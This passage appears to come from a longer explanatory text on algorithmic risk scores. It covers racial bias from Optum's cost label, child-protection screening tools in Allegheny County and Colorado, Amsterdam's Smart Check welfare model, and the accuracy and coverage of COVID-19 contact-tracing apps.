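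Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers, who were not paid for this work, hoped the company would include such changes in a future version.

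### What doctors did with the score

Optum called the study's conclusions misleading. In the statement Nature reported, it said the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide selection, and the most important was "the doctor's expertise". Doctors could in principle have spotted patients like Ruth, and the hospital's records show to what extent they did.

The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each score band as it did, but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

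The people who joined the programme had only 3.3% of the sample's active chronic conditions. An equally large group chosen by predicted illness alone would have had 7.6%. Doctors were not entirely to blame for this gap, because enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended. But the choice of label clearly still mattered, even though doctors could review patients.

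The study shows that the score directed help away from sicker patients. It did not follow those who missed out to see whether their health suffered, so the size of any harm is unknown.

### Whether cost was a legitimate target

Government Technology reported another reply from UnitedHealth Group after New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company in October 2019. The company said the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". Optum also criticized how the hospital had used the model, according to Healthcare Finance News.

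This would answer a charge of inaccuracy, but Obermeyer and colleagues had found the cost predictions accurate and objected to using them as a measure of need. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) makes the same distinction between developers who use cost as a proxy for health needs and those who want to know about cost itself. The second group includes a hospital planning next year's budget, and Medicare when it pays insurers more for patients who are likely to be expensive. Penn LDI's *Medicaid Risk Contracts In The New ACO LEAD Model* describes Franklin, an AI model that researchers built for that Medicare task.

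Obermeyer and colleagues accept that care management aims partly to reduce spending and that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. But a programme saves money only on care that it can prevent. A planned hip replacement will be expensive whether or not a nurse phones the patient every week. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home.

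For a hospital that only wanted to save money, avoidable cost would therefore be a better label than total cost, which Optum used. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured more of the avoidable spending than the total-cost model (21.5% compared with 18.7%) and raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Even the model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable spending as the total-cost model.

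The avoidable-cost model and the chronic-conditions model selected different people, so a hospital has to decide whether to put savings or illness first. It can't settle that by comparing the models' accuracy.

### How far a better label helps

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because doctors can record only the illnesses they find, and they find fewer in people who seldom see them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes in every group, but especially in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health was larger than one condition.

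The hospital wanted to find the people whom care management would help. It assumed that these were the people with the greatest need, and then used a score that measured need by cost. Changing the label to chronic conditions improves the measure of need but doesn't test whether the people with the greatest need are the ones who would benefit. Some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a general problem with proxy labels, because the recorded outcome often misses or poorly captures what decision-makers care about.

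A developer who has no better label may still be able to reduce the bias. Obermeyer and co-authors wrote in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies this. Its researchers trained simple and complex models to predict future cost, then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some inputs could make a model both more accurate and fairer. For instance, past spending may help predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, an influence a hospital would want to exclude.

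*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent support for changing the label. The researchers used 48,784 artificial records that Obermeyer's team had generated from the real ones and released publicly. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction, 1.35, was close to the observed average of 1.36. But predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for people with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records, and too high for healthier groups.

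This hurt Black patients in two ways. They were more likely to be in the underestimated third (49% of their records, compared with 33% for White patients). Within that third, the score underestimated their illness by 0.61 conditions more than it did for White patients. Modenesi and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their label. Across all records, switching the label from cost to chronic conditions shrank the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's illness relative to men's, but the chronic-conditions model did not. The data are artificial, so these results support the explanation but don't show what happened to real patients.

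### Cost labels since 2019

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, called it "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms did not have the same problem, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. He had some basis for this, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016 by how well they predicted cost. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) also found a similar bias in models that its researchers trained on a national survey to predict high spending.

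Researchers still develop models that predict cost to choose patients for care management. In *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management*, de Ruijter, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) predicted which Dutch hospital patients would remain expensive, but they recommend combining the prediction with a clinician's assessment of need. A Norwegian study from 2026, *Predicting high-cost healthcare users*, proposes using its models to target prevention. The models' main predictors include the previous year's costs.

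Other tools predict the use of care. In *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026) built a score from 38 chronic conditions. This is closer to a measure of illness, but they validated it on hospital admissions and high cost. The University of California, Los Angeles health system uses a model that predicts preventable admissions and emergency visits, according to UC Tech News' *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team Wins*. That target resembles the avoidable-cost label and can still miss people who don't go to hospital when they need to. These examples show that cost and utilisation labels remain in use, but not how common they are.

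None of these studies compares who received care before and after a health system changed its label. Optum's 84% reduction refers to differences in illness at equal scores, and the other gains come from simulations or stored data. A new label might change enrolment less than these results suggest if doctors, eligibility rules or patients' decisions strongly influence who joins.

A randomised trial at UCLA should show whether care management helps people with high predicted costs. In December 2024, UCLA began using predicted cost to enrol patients from Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. Each month the software lists the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. Staff contact a randomly chosen half, and the others wait ten months unless their doctor asks for earlier enrolment. The trial's analysis plan, *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* (2025),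 lists the main outcome as days alive and out of hospital in the first 120 days, with spending as a secondary outcome. The trial has no group chosen by illness, so it can't show whether a different label would have found patients who stood to gain more.

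## Risk scores in child protection and welfare

A high score from Optum's software could get a patient extra care, whereas child protection and welfare offices use similar scores to decide whom to investigate. An investigator may question a child's relatives and teachers, and in severe cases a court may order the child into foster care. But failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

US child protection agencies handle about four million calls a year reporting possible abuse or neglect (Grimon and Mills 2025, *Better Together?*). The agencies can't visit every family, and staff often have only minutes to decide which ones to investigate.

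### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the tool's risk score matters only for other reports, which mostly allege neglect. For these, county screeners recommend whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor approves the decision.

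Before 2016, screeners relied on their own judgement. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that screeners could look up a family's records but had little guidance on how to use them. The county couldn't tell whether a screener had checked the records. Screeners also never learned what later happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve.

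The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) condenses a family's records into one number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. Its developers trained it on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. The inputs covered everyone named in a report and included past contact with child protection, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. One model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the family.

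If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor agreed.

The county introduced a second version in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The tool now estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Grimon and Mills cite an AUROC of 0.72 for the tool from an internal county report.

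### When screeners saw the wrong score

After the launch, the county found that a technical fault sometimes made the database send the tool zeros where a family had a record. This made some scores too low and others too high. Most of the scores screeners saw were still correct or close to correct, but a few were off by more than 12 points.

De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Screeners sent 66% of all reports labelled mandatory to an investigator, compared with 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. They overrode the other 43%, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

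Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the reports they looked into whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch. But among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so staff had not simply ignored the tool.

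The screeners did much better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, where even very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions. But the screeners had advantages. They knew what the caller had said, they could open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the launch would do as well.

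The study also judged decisions mainly against the score the tool should have shown. It is good evidence that screeners can work around missing data, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular child.

### Racial disparities with and without staff

More than half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the population is Black. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of staff who used the AFST with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with corrected data from the county.

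| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| AFST alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating 58% of all children, more than staff did. That higher rate could by itself widen a racial gap measured in percentage points. But the relative gap would also have been wider, with Black children 1.36 times as likely as White children to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times when staff decided.

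Staff narrowed the gap partly by discounting old records. In a summary for GroupLens (2022), one of the researchers describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

The corrected data also overturned the team's finding that the AFST alone was more accurate than staff. In the original analysis, the tool made the right decision for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, as judged by the outcomes that the tool was built to predict. In the new analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate. The racial comparison changed very little.

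Rittenhouse and colleagues call the algorithm-only comparison "purely theoretical", because the developers never meant the AFST to decide alone. They instead compare decisions on reports from 2010 to 2020, before and after the launch. Before the AFST, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. The gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Rittenhouse's two co-authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, developed the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

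An algorithm that would widen the gap by itself could still narrow it when staff use it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the narrowing came mostly from high-scoring reports, which the county now investigates by default. Staff may previously have overlooked some White families with long records. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a hint of this in the early data, where investigations of the highest-scoring children rose for both groups but slightly more for White children, though they found no significant overall effect on disparities. The first two rows of the table also show little change, so the size of the benefit depends on the period and on how researchers count reports.

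Stanford researchers found a larger effect in an evaluation for the county, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). It found that high-scoring children became substantially more likely to be investigated and low-scoring children less likely. There were also fewer removals after an investigation, and racial gaps narrowed.

Some of these changes probably had other causes. After the launch, the share of investigated neglect reports that led the county to open a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, where the score is not used. The evaluation's later period, from October 2019 to March 2021, also included the first year of the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for many differences but could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes.

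### Objections to the inputs and the target

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group audited the AFST. Their paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats the developers' technical choices as policy decisions. For example, showing a family's highest score is a choice about how much suspicion to attach to a household when only one child has a troubling record.

The audit found that the tool could rate households with disabled people as higher risk than other households. ACLU of Florida adds that other designs could have been less discriminatory with no meaningful loss of accuracy. HRDAG (2023) objects that some of the inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who have no way to clear their names. For example, a parent who once used a county mental health service can't undo that record, even if the family is doing well now. The US Department of Justice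 also became concerned about the tool's effect on disabled parents.

The ACLU says it asked the county and the developers to comment on its findings and received no response. More generally, the county defends the AFST as a support for professional judgement. It also cites an ethical review it published, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. That is a reasonable defence of using some kind of score, but it doesn't address the ACLU's point that a less discriminatory version might be just as accurate.

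Critics also question the use of removal as the target. Officials and a judge decide whether to remove a child, so removal is a proxy for harm, as spending was a proxy for illness. A child can suffer harm without being removed, and officials can remove a child who would have been safe at home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, blurs this difference by saying that the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years".

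The web page describes the AFST as still in use, ten years after its launch.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran a trial of a similar tool, also built by Vaithianathan's team, in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five staff there review the new reports and decide which families to investigate, choosing about 30%.

In a trial of 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, the software showed the score for some families, chosen at random, and hid it for the others. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group. In an earlier trial elsewhere, researchers had randomised teams by day, so families could move between groups, which made any effect harder to detect.

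The Colorado tool also predicts removal within two years, and its AUROC is 0.76. Most of its predictive power comes from a family's past contact with child protection. The tool does not use race or the new allegation. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. More than half of the children with the highest score are therefore expected to stay at home.

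The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records. Child protection staff control investigations and removals, but not whether a child arrives at a hospital with a broken arm. The score also predicted hospital visits linked to maltreatment, although the developers had not trained the model on hospital records. In Colorado, at least, the tool was therefore predicting more than what officials would do.

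| Hospital visits per child | Score hidden | Change when staff could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

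All six measures fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. For injuries, the figures are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. When Grimon and Mills combined the six measures into one index of harm, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results, but a simple count of relevant visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.10).

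The largest reported effect was among the children who suffered the most harm. About 1.5% of children in the group whose scores were hidden were in the most-harmed 1% of the whole sample, and access to the score cut that share by 60%. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance either. They found no clear change in removals or in new reports about the same children, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

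The trial gives encouraging but borderline evidence that the tool protected children. This evidence is still stronger than the before-and-after comparisons from Allegheny County. The tool's developers supported the trial, but the outcomes came from hospitals, whose staff were not involved in the trial.

The evidence on race is more limited. When the score was hidden, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams could see it. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

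The gap in hospital harm between disadvantaged children and others also seemed to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software error. Allegheny County's summary of the research still lists the reduction as significant.

### How a disputed score can improve decisions

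Staff in Colorado looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, but they didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. If the benefit is real, it came from choosing differently among families with similar scores.

Several results fit this explanation. When teams could see the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it was hidden. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had slightly fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards. The difference was clearest among uninvestigated children with a score of 20. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, compared with 0.1 when teams could see it. With the score, teams seem to have judged better which high-risk families they could safely leave alone.

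When the score was available, staff mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and used words such as "new" and "prior" more. The improvement was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped because it saved staff from piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed.

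Suppose a team has time to investigate only one of two families. The Reeds score 19 because of a long history with the agency, but a social worker already visits them every week, and the new call is about missed school. The Coles score 7 because they have hardly any history, but the caller says a new partner has moved in and the youngest child has a bruise. If the county simply followed the scores, it would investigate the Reeds. Without scores, the team might spend most of its discussion reading the Reeds' file. With the score, it can take in that history quickly and ask what another visit would add, and it may well choose the Coles.

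The score estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home, while the team has to judge where an investigation would do the most good. Even if the score is a poor guide to that, it can still help if staff know what it leaves out. Staff in Colorado knew, because the developers had kept the new allegation out of the model and managers had trained them not to rely on the score alone.

That also limits how far the result applies elsewhere. Allegheny County makes an investigation the default for its highest-scoring families, whereas Colorado's teams were free to disregard the score. Grimon and Mills estimated that if the algorithm alone had chosen which families to investigate, children would probably have done no better than they did with teams that could see the score, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. More Hispanic and low-income children would also have been investigated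 than when staff decided without the algorithm.

After the trial, the Colorado county made the score available for all families. Some other US states have held back from adopting such tools because of concerns about bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check scored applications for welfare benefits in Amsterdam. It was meant to help staff decide which applications to investigate for possible ineligibility, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The city wanted to show that it could detect welfare fraud with AI while protecting applicants' rights. In response to a public records request, it gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw several versions of the model and data on how those versions had scored real applicants. The Pulitzer Center describes the news organizations' investigation.

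Amsterdam took more precautions than most cities, including privacy, human rights and ethical assessments. According to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's blog post, the model used 15 criteria and left out sensitive ones. It was an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up separate contributions from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Even so, tests before launch showed bias against migrants and men. Leaving out nationality and sex doesn't prevent such bias, because other facts about a person, such as how often they have moved, may differ between groups.

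To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. A common method gives each combination of group *g* and result *y* the weight

weight = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

where *P* is the share of the records. Suppose the city has records of 1,000 past investigations, half of them of migrants and half of Dutch nationals.

| Past investigations | People | Weight | Weighted number |
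|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, problem found | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Migrants, no problem | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |
| Dutch nationals, problem found | 100 | 1.50 | 150 |
| Dutch nationals, no problem | 400 | 0.875 | 350 |

In the original records, investigators found a problem with 40% of migrants and 20% of Dutch nationals. After weighting, the rate is 30% for both groups. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to associate characteristics common among migrants with fraud.

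### Why the correction didn't last

The city then ran a pilot on live applications and found that Smart Check was still neither fair nor effective. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reported that some biases remained, including one against women. According to the consultant's blog post, the model now unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women instead of migrants and men.

Reweighting can fail this way because it balances the model on the old records, and new applicants may differ from the people in them. Suppose the corrected model flags anyone who has moved several times recently or whose savings are close to the legal limit, and that nobody fits both descriptions. The table shows how many eligible applicants the model would wrongly flag.

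| Applicants who qualify | Recent moves | Savings near the limit | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, old records | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Dutch nationals, old records | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| Migrants, new applicants | 12% | 5% | 17% |
| Dutch nationals, new applicants | 8% | 22% | 30% |

On the old records, the model looks perfectly fair by this measure. Among the new applicants, fewer migrants have moved recently and more Dutch nationals have savings near the limit, so the same model wrongly flags Dutch nationals almost twice as often as migrants. This is covariate shift, which can also make a medical model less accurate at a new hospital.

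Old records may also be a poor guide because they show results only for people whom officials chose to investigate. If caseworkers investigated migrants on slight suspicion but Dutch nationals only on strong evidence, the two groups in the records are not comparable, and no set of weights based on those records alone can show what caseworkers would have found had they investigated everyone else.

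Correcting one difference can also create another. If the new weights lead the model to flag more Dutch nationals, and most of the people it adds are women, correcting for nationality will bias it against women. Developers can weight for nationality and sex together, but each combination then contains fewer people, so the weights depend more on chance.

Any of these could produce a reversal like Amsterdam's. Rebalancing the model again, this time on the pilot data, might not have solved the problem, because the next group of applicants might differ too. Even a fair version would have been worth using only if it helped staff find more applicants who didn't qualify.

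The city scrapped Smart Check after the pilot. The Algorithm Register lists it as out of use, with an end date of September 2023.

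## Contact-tracing apps and border testing in the pandemic

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applicants before deciding whether to keep it. In 2020, governments felt they had no time for such a trial and released contact-tracing apps to millions of people within months of the first COVID-19 cases. Most of these apps used fixed rules or simple statistical estimates, not machine learning. But like sepsis alerts and child-protection scores, they automatically estimated people's risk, and someone had to act on the result. The apps also reached the public, unlike most of the diagnostic models that researchers built from chest images and coughs in the same period.

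In manual contact tracing, health workers interview each infected person and call their recent close contacts. The work is slow, and people can't name the strangers they sat beside on a train. The apps' designers hoped to solve both problems.

### From a radio signal to a notification

Germany, Italy, Switzerland, and England and Wales all had contact-tracing apps that used a system Google and Apple built for their phones. Suppose Maya and Tom both have such an app and sit near each other on a train.

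1. Several times a second, Maya's phone sends out a Bluetooth message. It contains a random code, which changes about every ten minutes, and the power at which the phone is transmitting.
2. About every four minutes, Tom's phone listens for these messages and records the codes and the strength of the signals.
3. Tom's phone subtracts the strength it received from the power Maya's phone used. The difference is the attenuation, in decibels (dB). Signals normally weaken as they travel, so low attenuation suggests that the phones are close together.
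4. Maya later tests positive and agrees to let the app warn others. Tom's phone downloads the keys to her codes from a server and finds a match.
5. Tom's app works out how long the attenuation stayed low. If the result passes a threshold, the app notifies him.

Most apps tried to reproduce the usual definition of a close contact, which was someone who had spent at least 15 minutes within 2 metres of an infected person. Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, set out the rules that three national apps were using that June. The Swiss app calculated

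exposure = *B*₁ + 0.5 × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the number of minutes below 50 dB and *B*₂ the number between 50 and 55 dB. It sent a notification if the result was over 15. If Tom's phone recorded 8 minutes in the first band and 10 in the second, his exposure was 13 and he heard nothing. The Italian app counted every minute below 73 dB in full, so it would have notified him.

The National Health Service (NHS) app in England and Wales estimated the distance itself and gave each encounter a risk score, as Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023) explain in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*. The score was the product of closeness, duration and infectiousness. On a scale where 15 minutes at 2 metres counts as 1, it can be written as

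risk score = (*t* / 15) × (4 / *d*²) × *I*

where *t* is the time in minutes and *d* the distance in metres, with anything under 1 metre counted as 1. *I* depends on when the infected person's symptoms began and is 0, 1 or 2.5. The app divided long encounters into windows of up to 30 minutes and notified the user if any single window scored more than 1.11. At the standard infectiousness of 1, that took about 17 minutes at 2 metres or just over 4 minutes at 1 metre.

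The app scored each window separately. At the standard infectiousness, someone who worked 3 metres from an infected colleague for eight hours would therefore score at most 0.89 in each window and never get a notification, even though the scores for the day would add up to about 14.

### Measurements on a tram and a bus

All these rules assume that attenuation is a reasonable guide to distance. To test this, Leith and Farrell gave seven volunteers identical Google phones and seated them in a Dublin tram for three sessions of 15 minutes. The sessions produced measurements for 108 pairs of phone positions, about half of them within 2 metres of each other. They then applied the three national rules to these measurements.

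| App | Rule for a notification | Pairs within 2 m notified | Pairs further apart notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Time below 50 dB, plus half the time at 50–55 dB, is over 15 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| Germany | Time below 55 dB, plus half the time at 55–63 dB, is over 10 minutes | 9% | 9% |
| Italy | Time below 73 dB is over 15 minutes | About 50% | About 50% |

The German figures come from the paper's detailed results, although according to its abstract the German rule triggered no notifications. Either way, none of the rules could distinguish near passengers from distant ones, and picking passengers at random would have worked about as well.

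The most likely cause is the tram's metal walls, floor and ceiling. They reflect radio waves, so a signal can reach a distant phone by several routes and arrive as strong as one from the next seat. Along the aisle, attenuation rose over the first 1.5 metres, stayed roughly level to 2.5 metres, jumped where two carriages joined, and then fell as the phones moved further apart.

People also affected the signal, because the human body absorbs Bluetooth's radio waves and a small change in a phone's angle can alter the reading. When the volunteers swapped seats, the attenuation between the same two seats often changed by as much as 10 dB. In open space, 10 dB corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in distance, so a passenger 2 metres away could appear to be 0.6 metres away or more than 6. An app can't simply correct for this, because the effect is inconsistent. When two volunteers put their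 phones in their pockets, attenuation rose for some pairs and fell for others.

In a 2021 companion study with the same main title, Leith and Farrell measured 60 pairs of positions on a Dublin bus, all within 2 metres of each other for 15 minutes. The Swiss rule detected none of them, and a simpler rule like Italy's detected at most 5%. The study included no pairs further apart, so it can't show how many false alarms these rules would raise.

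Both studies were a hard test because each session lasted only as long as the shortest encounter that was supposed to count. When Leith and Farrell lowered the Italian rule's limit to 10 minutes, it detected 80% of the close pairs on the tram, but it also flagged 80% of the pairs that were not close. Distance is also only a proxy for infection, which is what the apps' users cared about. In a Swiss survey, *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing*, 30% of tested app users who received a notification were positive, compared with 8% of those who did not. The 30% figure is very uncertain (confidence interval 12% to 54%), but it suggests that the Swiss app found some infected people in everyday life.

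### How many contacts an app can cover

An app can detect an encounter only if both people use it. If a share *a* of the population has the app and people mix at random, the share of encounters it covers is

coverage = *a* × *a* = *a*²

If 28% of people use a contact-tracing app, it covers only about 8% of encounters (0.28²), because both people must have it. To cover half of all encounters, 71% of the population must use the app.

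People don't mix at random, which can raise coverage. Suppose half the population lives in towns where 50% use the app and half in towns where 6% do, and nobody meets anyone from the other kind of town. Overall use is still 28%, but coverage is the average of 25% and 0.36%, or nearly 13%.

The formula also assumes that infected people are as likely to use the app as everyone else. If they aren't, coverage is the share of cases with the app multiplied by the share of their contacts with it. In Italy, according to *"Immuni" and the National Health System*, downloads of the national app by the end of 2021 equalled 36.7% of the eligible population. Squaring that figure gives coverage of 13%. But the app had identified less than 1% of the country's COVID-19 cases, so it could have warned fewer than 0.4% of infected people's contacts.

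The 28% in the first example is an early estimate for the NHS app from *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021). *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) put the share at 23%, with better data from mid-December 2020. Between 71% and 88% of those users had contact tracing switched on. If 80% did, the share with working contact tracing was about 18% and coverage was about 3%, before accounting for infected users who did not agree to notify their contacts.

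### COVIDSafe in Australia

Australia launched COVIDSafe in April 2020, after a few weeks of development. A modelling study had projected that the app would cut cases by 25% if 27% of the population downloaded it. Unlike the European apps, COVIDSafe uploaded an infected user's records to a national database if the user consented. Health workers then checked each suggested contact before asking anyone to quarantine.

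Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia*, followed all 619 eligible cases in the state from May to November 2020. Only 137 of them (22%) used the app, although 44% of adults in a national survey said they had downloaded it. Staff could use the data of 92 people. The app had recorded no contacts for 60 of them and had suggested a total of 205 contacts for the other 32.

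Staff judged that 79 of the 205 people the app flagged were close contacts, a positive predictive value of 39%. The rest included neighbours in blocks of flats, diners in adjoining restaurants and people waiting in separate cars at testing centres. Bluetooth signals pass through walls and windows that would have blocked the virus. Manual tracers had already found 62 of the 79, so the app added 17 people, none of whom turned out to be infected.

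Low uptake explains only part of this. Manual tracers found more than 25,300 close contacts in the same period. If contacts used the app at the same rate as cases, a flawless app would have found about 5% of them, or roughly 1,200 people, but COVIDSafe found 79. Vogt and colleagues made the same assumption about contacts when they estimated that the app detected 15% of the close contacts it could have found. One cause of the low detection rate was that iPhones don't let an app run Bluetooth constantly in the background if the data will leave the phone.

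The government had also commissioned an evaluation, Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021). It found that the app had identified no new contacts in Queensland or in Victoria, where 1,833 infected people reported using it. Staff couldn't download the app's data, so they read it on a screen and typed it into their own systems. Then they had to work out which contacts were false and which they already knew about. Some told Vogt's team that this work occasionally delayed their calls to real contacts. Neither evaluation measured whether such delays led to infections.

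The same team's later article, *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers* (2022), reports that the app cost A$7.7 million to develop and run up to April 2021. That is about A$450,000 for each of the 17 extra contacts, though the cost covers the whole country and a longer period than the contact count.

The app also had little room to improve on manual tracing, because tracers in New South Wales were finding about 41 contacts per case. The percentage of an app's contacts that manual tracers missed can look good even when the app finds hardly anyone. COVIDSafe found only 79 contacts, but 17 of them (22%) were new, which is better than Norway's first app did by a similar measure. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) estimates that manual tracers could not have identified at least 11%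 of the close contacts the Norwegian app discovered.

A small trial in Singapore pointed to similar weaknesses in TraceTogether, the app on which Australia had based COVIDSafe. Researchers tested TraceTogether on 18 hospital doctors in May 2020, when COVIDSafe was already in use. According to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, the app detected none of the doctors' relevant contacts over ten days, while a wearable tag detected 97%.

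### Phone-location tracing in Israel

Israel avoided low uptake by tracing contacts without asking people to install anything. From March 2020, its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, used mobile phone location data to find people who had been near a confirmed case, and the health ministry texted them orders to quarantine. This made *a* in the coverage formula close to 1.

However, location data of this kind does not reliably show whether two people shared the same air. It may not distinguish two floors of a building, or someone inside a shop from someone in a car outside. Many people appealed against their quarantine orders, some because they had been at home at the time of the supposed contact, and officials cancelled many of the orders. These errors were more serious than COVIDSafe's false contacts, because staff checked each COVIDSafe contact before telling anyone to stay at home.

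### How many cases the NHS app prevented

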